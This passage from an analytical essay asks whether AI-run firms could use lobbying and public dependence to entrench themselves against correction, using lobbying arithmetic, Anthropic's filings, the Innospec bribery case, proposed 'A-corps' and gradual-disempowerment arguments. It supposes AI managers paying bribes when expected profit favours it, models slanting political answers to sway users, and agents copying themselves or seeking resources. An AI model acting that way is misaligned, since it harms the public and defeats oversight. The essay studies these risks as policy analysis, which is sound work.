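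AI companies can also have revenue and still lose money. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI lost $13.5 billion. But a company can pay for politics with investors' money instead of profits. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, about a thousand times what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 elections.

Such a company can also have a lot to lose. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Williams calculates that it needs yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to cover commitments on that scale. As in Coate and Morris's model, investments that a firm can't recover give it a stronger reason to fight any rule that would reduce its sales. They also make the firm more likely to fail if sales fall short.

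Fast growth helps correction in one way, by making victims appear sooner. If a product seriously injures one customer in 10,000 each year, a firm with 1,000 customers will injure one person every ten years on average. With 243,000 customers, it will injure about 24 people a year, and doctors or journalists will probably notice. This doesn't help with slow or hidden harms, such as those of lead. Even a company's own checks can lag behind its sales. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

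The first premise is therefore plausible for a few years, especially for a firm that starts small, but much less plausible for a firm already large enough to worry a government.

### How much cheaper influence could become

The trials showed that AI can write letters, legal drafts and persuasive messages at low cost. How this affects loop gain depends on how much of the price of delay comes from this work.

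The firm in the earlier example earns $200 million a year, spends a tenth of it on politics and pays $50 million for each year of delay. Its loop gain is 0.4, so one extra year of delay grows to 1.67 years. If $20 million of the $50 million pays for research, drafting and letters, and AI cuts that part by 90%, a year of delay costs $32 million. The gain then rises to about 0.63, and one extra year grows to 2.67 years. If AI did this work for free, a year of delay would cost $30 million and the gain would be 0.67, still below 1. The remaining $30 million pays for things that AI does not make much cheaper, such as donations, television advertising and the contacts of former officials.

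A tobacco company with human executives can save this money too by buying the same software, and so can the health groups that oppose it. An AI-run firm's own advantage would be speed and attention. It could read every bill in fifty state legislatures on the day it appeared and respond within hours, without waiting for executives to meet. This would help most against obscure bills that few others are following.

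Companies that provide popular AI models can also influence the public in a way that others can't, because millions of people ask those models about politics. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that AI companies may use their own systems to turn public opinion in favour of further development. Slightly slanting a model's answers would cost almost nothing and would not appear in any lobbying disclosure. But it would be risky, because outsiders might notice the slant by asking several models the same questions and comparing the answers.

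Cheap influence may also lose value as it becomes common. An official learns much less from 20,000 letters written by one program than from 20,000 that each took a person an hour to write. The second premise probably holds for a small firm that could not otherwise afford a campaign. It matters less for the largest companies, which could already pay for far more political work than they do.

### Profit, prison and AI managers

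A firm told to maximise profit has a reason to lobby whenever lobbying pays, whether people or AI systems run it. An AI manager would not have to want power for its own sake, or break any rule, since lobbying is legal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more resources or continued operation can help an AI system complete its task even if neither is its goal. They add that this does not mean every capable system must seek power.

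The larger difference between human and AI managers is in criminal responsibility. *Supersize me* reproduces Judge Goymer's remarks when he sentenced the Innospec executives. He said that a company "is not an automated machine" and that the people at the top should therefore bear a heavy responsibility under criminal law. He applied this to the former chief executive Dennis Kerrison, who had not started the bribery but learned of it early and could have stopped it. Kerrison's successor, Paul Jennings, said the chairman had told him the company had always done things this way, but Goymer still held Jennings substantially responsible.

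An AI-run firm operates almost automatically. Its owner might collect dividends without learning that an AI agent had paid an official, and a court can't imprison the agent.

Suppose a bribe would bring in $20 million and has a 10% chance of leading to a $60 million fine. The expected gain is $14 million, so an AI system that maximized only expected profit would pay the bribe. A human manager would also face a 10% chance of prison, and many would refuse. To deter the AI system with money alone, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, and the firm would have to be able to pay it.

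The threat of prison also gives conspirators a reason to betray one another. David Turner, an Innospec director, pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution, and received a suspended sentence of sixteen months instead of a likely four-year sentence. Prosecutors can't offer an AI agent a shorter sentence, but they may not need to if the firm has to keep records of the agent's messages and payments, which can be fuller than the records left by a conversation between executives.

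Fear of punishment does not always deter people. Innospec's managers paid bribes for years despite the risk of prison, and Kerrison was sentenced nine years after leaving the top job. An AI manager has no retirement date, so if it were instructed to maximise the firm's long-term value, it might count future damages more fully than a human would. It might then withdraw a dangerous product sooner, as long as the firm expected to pay for the harm.

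An AI manager's conduct depends partly on its instructions, which the firm's owners choose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company that must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. An AI-run firm could have a similar charter. Nobody has tested whether such a charter would make an AI manager lobby less, and an owner who wanted only profit would have no reason to adopt it.

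The third premise is therefore very likely true for profitable, legal lobbying. AI managers are less certain to bribe or deceive officials, since some models broke rules in business simulations and others did not.

### Companies that AI could run and courts could sue

Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, partly closes the gap in responsibility by requiring directors to be natural persons. An AI-run firm incorporated there still has people whom a court can question. But directors may approve whatever the AI system proposes, and it may be hard to prove that they knew about a crime.

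*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company for this situation. It starts from the problem that it is hard to tell which AI system did what. In an imagined example, a home assistant creates seventeen copies of itself to improve a family's internet connection and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The records name an agent that nobody will claim, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

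Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. It would work as follows:

1. The human owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate.
2. The manager can pass limited permissions to other AI agents, such as permission to spend up to a certain amount.
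3. Every contract or payment must carry the certificate, and the law ignores any that does not.
4. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take its assets. It can also hold the owners responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The last step, like Goymer's reasoning about Kerrison, depends on what the person in charge could have stopped. Taking the A-corp's assets is instead meant to influence the AI systems directly. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so a competent agent would avoid conduct that cost the company more than it gained. They also expect badly organised A-corps to waste their resources and fail, leaving those whose agents pursue consistent goals and respond predictably to penalties.

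This would close part of the gap, but an A-corp that paid its profits to its owners every month would have little left when a victim won a lawsuit. Compulsory insurance or a minimum reserve would help. Lawmakers could also make owners return recent dividends.

A bigger difficulty for this argument is that liability can't keep a firm out of politics. It makes delay less profitable, but it applies to unlawful conduct, and most political spending is lawful. An agent that responds rationally to penalties also has a reason to campaign for smaller ones. If an A-corp expected to pay $100 million in damages a year, it would gain from spending $10 million on a law that halved them.

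### From influence to entrenchment

Even a very influential firm can lose its influence at the next election. The fourth premise therefore needs a reason why that influence would last after most voters and officials had turned against the firm.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because voters can remove them and partly because governments need people's work. Citizens pay most taxes, run government offices, and serve as police officers and soldiers. A government that treats them too badly loses revenue or faces officials who refuse its orders. If AI systems did most of this work, elections could continue while governments came under less pressure to serve people.

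Taxes are the clearest case. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of American output for more than a century. If most income instead went to companies that used AI, governments would depend on taxing those companies and have less reason to keep citizens educated, productive and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue. Rulers of these states need less from ordinary taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

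They also describe nearly the same loop. Companies would use their growing economic power to influence policy and public opinion, which would bring them more economic power. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the same companies would be influencing the state.

The comparison with oil supports only part of the fourth premise. Oil revenue can make a government less dependent on its citizens without making it obedient to an oil company. Saudi Arabia, for example, had taken full ownership of the American-founded Aramco by 1980. A government that no longer needed its citizens could seize an AI-run firm just as easily. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which suggests that institutions also matter. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore explains how the public might lose power better than it explains why a particular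 firm would keep it.

Dependence on a firm's services may protect it more reliably than the taxes it pays. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could stop governments from restraining advanced AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. He rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, but society's dependence on AI and public support for it as difficult to reverse. He also indicates that company influence and society's dependence make each other worse. A company can lobby for its product to spread, and its lobbying becomes stronger as more people rely on the product.

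These ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he works at an institute that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. He was writing about limits on training powerful models, not about AI-run firms. But the difference between the two ratings fits the history of harmful products. Mexico's tobacco companies lost much of their protection when a new party took power, while American drivers could not give up leaded gasoline immediately because their cars and local refineries depended on it.

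The longer a firm would take to replace, the more its customers' dependence protects it. Suppose an AI-run firm provides a service that hospitals and banks use, and its product does $10 billion of harm a year. If shutting it down would cost the public $1 billion a day and a replacement would take thirty days, the shutdown would cost $30 billion. Avoided harm would take three years to offset that cost, so few politicians would try it. If a replacement could take over in three days, the shutdown would cost $3 billion, which avoided harm would offset in less than four months.

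Sienicki and Sienicki's test for permanent loss of control includes whether people can still replace the AI system. They argue that handing decisions to AI does not meet the test as long as people keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. On this test, a hospital that uses AI for everything but can switch suppliers within a week is less at risk than one that uses it for a single essential task its staff no longer know how to do any other way.

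The fourth premise is the weakest on present evidence. An AI-run firm could entrench itself, but this would take years of dependence on the firm, which a government can see and limit.

### Forces that could stop the process

A limit like the one in Callander and colleagues' model would stop an AI-run firm from growing indefinitely, but the firm could still entrench itself against correction, because the leader in that model stays protected permanently.

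Public anger is a more promising check. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that worsens the danger. People who see their position threatened form movements, strike and vote, and may do so before the most powerful systems arrive. Jedlička's term "social singularity" means a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI. The votes against data centers in November 2026 were a small example of early opposition.

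Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection and answer that AI could also give states and companies more influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise, and that a government with AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms includes attachment as well as resistance. People who rely on an AI companion or assistant might campaign to protect the firm that provides it, as TikTok's users did when Congress threatened the app. Voters might also direct their anger at the wrong target, blocking a new data center but leaving in place the contract that makes a city dependent on one supplier.

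Rival firms make it hard for any one company to become indispensable. OpenAI has been losing ground to Google and Anthropic, and Amazon released a new model in the first week of December. Anthropic is also far from entrenched. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and could cut it off from the customers it reaches through them.

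However, rivals can defend an industry together, as the tobacco companies did. AI-run firms might also be less independent than they look if many used the same few models. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) suggests treating some AI systems as a centre of power separate from people, governments and businesses, with checks and balances among all four, because these systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and coordinate logistics with little human involvement. If one model ran a hundred shops, a rule aimed at each shop's owner could miss the source of a shared fault. But treating the model as a separate power might distract from the company that built it and profits from it.

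Regulators can also use AI, which could shorten the lag. An agency might spend two of the five years drafting a rule and answering comments. If AI cut those two years to six months, the lag would fall to three and a half years, and a firm that tripled every year would be 47 times its original size at correction instead of 243 times. Court cases and votes would still take as long. An agency that relied on the regulated firm's own model to judge the evidence would also give that firm a new way to capture it.

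Sienicki and Sienicki describe the contest between firms and regulators as a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control. They warn that neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, and that a growing gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because existing safeguards may have spare margin. Claims that regulators are falling behind therefore need evidence about particular tasks, such as how long an agency takes to detect a fault.

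A state can shut a firm down by freezing its bank accounts, canceling contracts, and ordering data centers to stop serving it. An AI-run firm is vulnerable to these measures because it can't operate without money or computing power. Even very large AI companies have to take the government seriously. Anthropic, for example, lists a legal fight with the US Department of War among the risks to its investors.

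Closing a firm is easier than getting rid of the AI system that ran it. Barnett notes that the best freely available models take up about one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. Another firm, perhaps in another country, could start using a copy. But that firm would need its own customers, contracts and bank account, and it would not inherit the old firm's political allies, so shutting a firm down can end its influence even if the software survives. The main obstacle to a shutdown would be the losses to everyone who depended on the firm.

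### What entrenchment would look like at the start

The table lists observations that would be better evidence of entrenchment than fast growth, high profits and a large political budget, because firms can have all three and still lose. Each observation has an innocent explanation that researchers would have to rule out.

| Observation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| A correction that most voters and officials support keeps failing | Its supporters disagree about the details, or courts object for sound reasons |
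| A new law makes later correction harder, for example by blocking state rules without a national rule or by giving the firm immunity from lawsuits | The law also sets a strong standard for everyone |
| Public services could not replace the firm within a few weeks | The service is new, and other suppliers are catching up |
| A government gets a large and rising share of its revenue from the firm | The firm is simply successful, and the government still restricts it |
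| Regulators can check the firm only with its own models or data | The agency is short of experts for the moment |
| Each further year of delay costs the firm less than the last | The newer proposals are weaker or less popular |

The first observation best matches the definition of entrenchment, but it may come too late to be useful. The second and third would probably come earlier. Congress had not passed a law of the second kind by early December 2026, although the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws would have been one.

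Governments could test the third observation directly. A hospital or tax office could switch off its main AI supplier for one day each year, use a backup, and record how much work it completed. If it managed 90% of its normal work in the first year and 40% three years later, it would have become more dependent on the supplier, whatever the supplier had spent on lobbying. How much a firm must spend to delay correction is harder to measure, as is true of lobbying's effects in general, but researchers could at least compare similar bills over time.

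Barnett thinks governments should not wait for a clear warning, because nobody knows where the points of no return are. That uncertainty is a good reason for cheap precautions that a government can later undo, such as requiring a second supplier for essential services, keeping a public register of who owns each AI-run firm, and holding named people responsible for its political spending. It is a weaker reason for closing firms that have harmed nobody, since it could justify almost any restriction.
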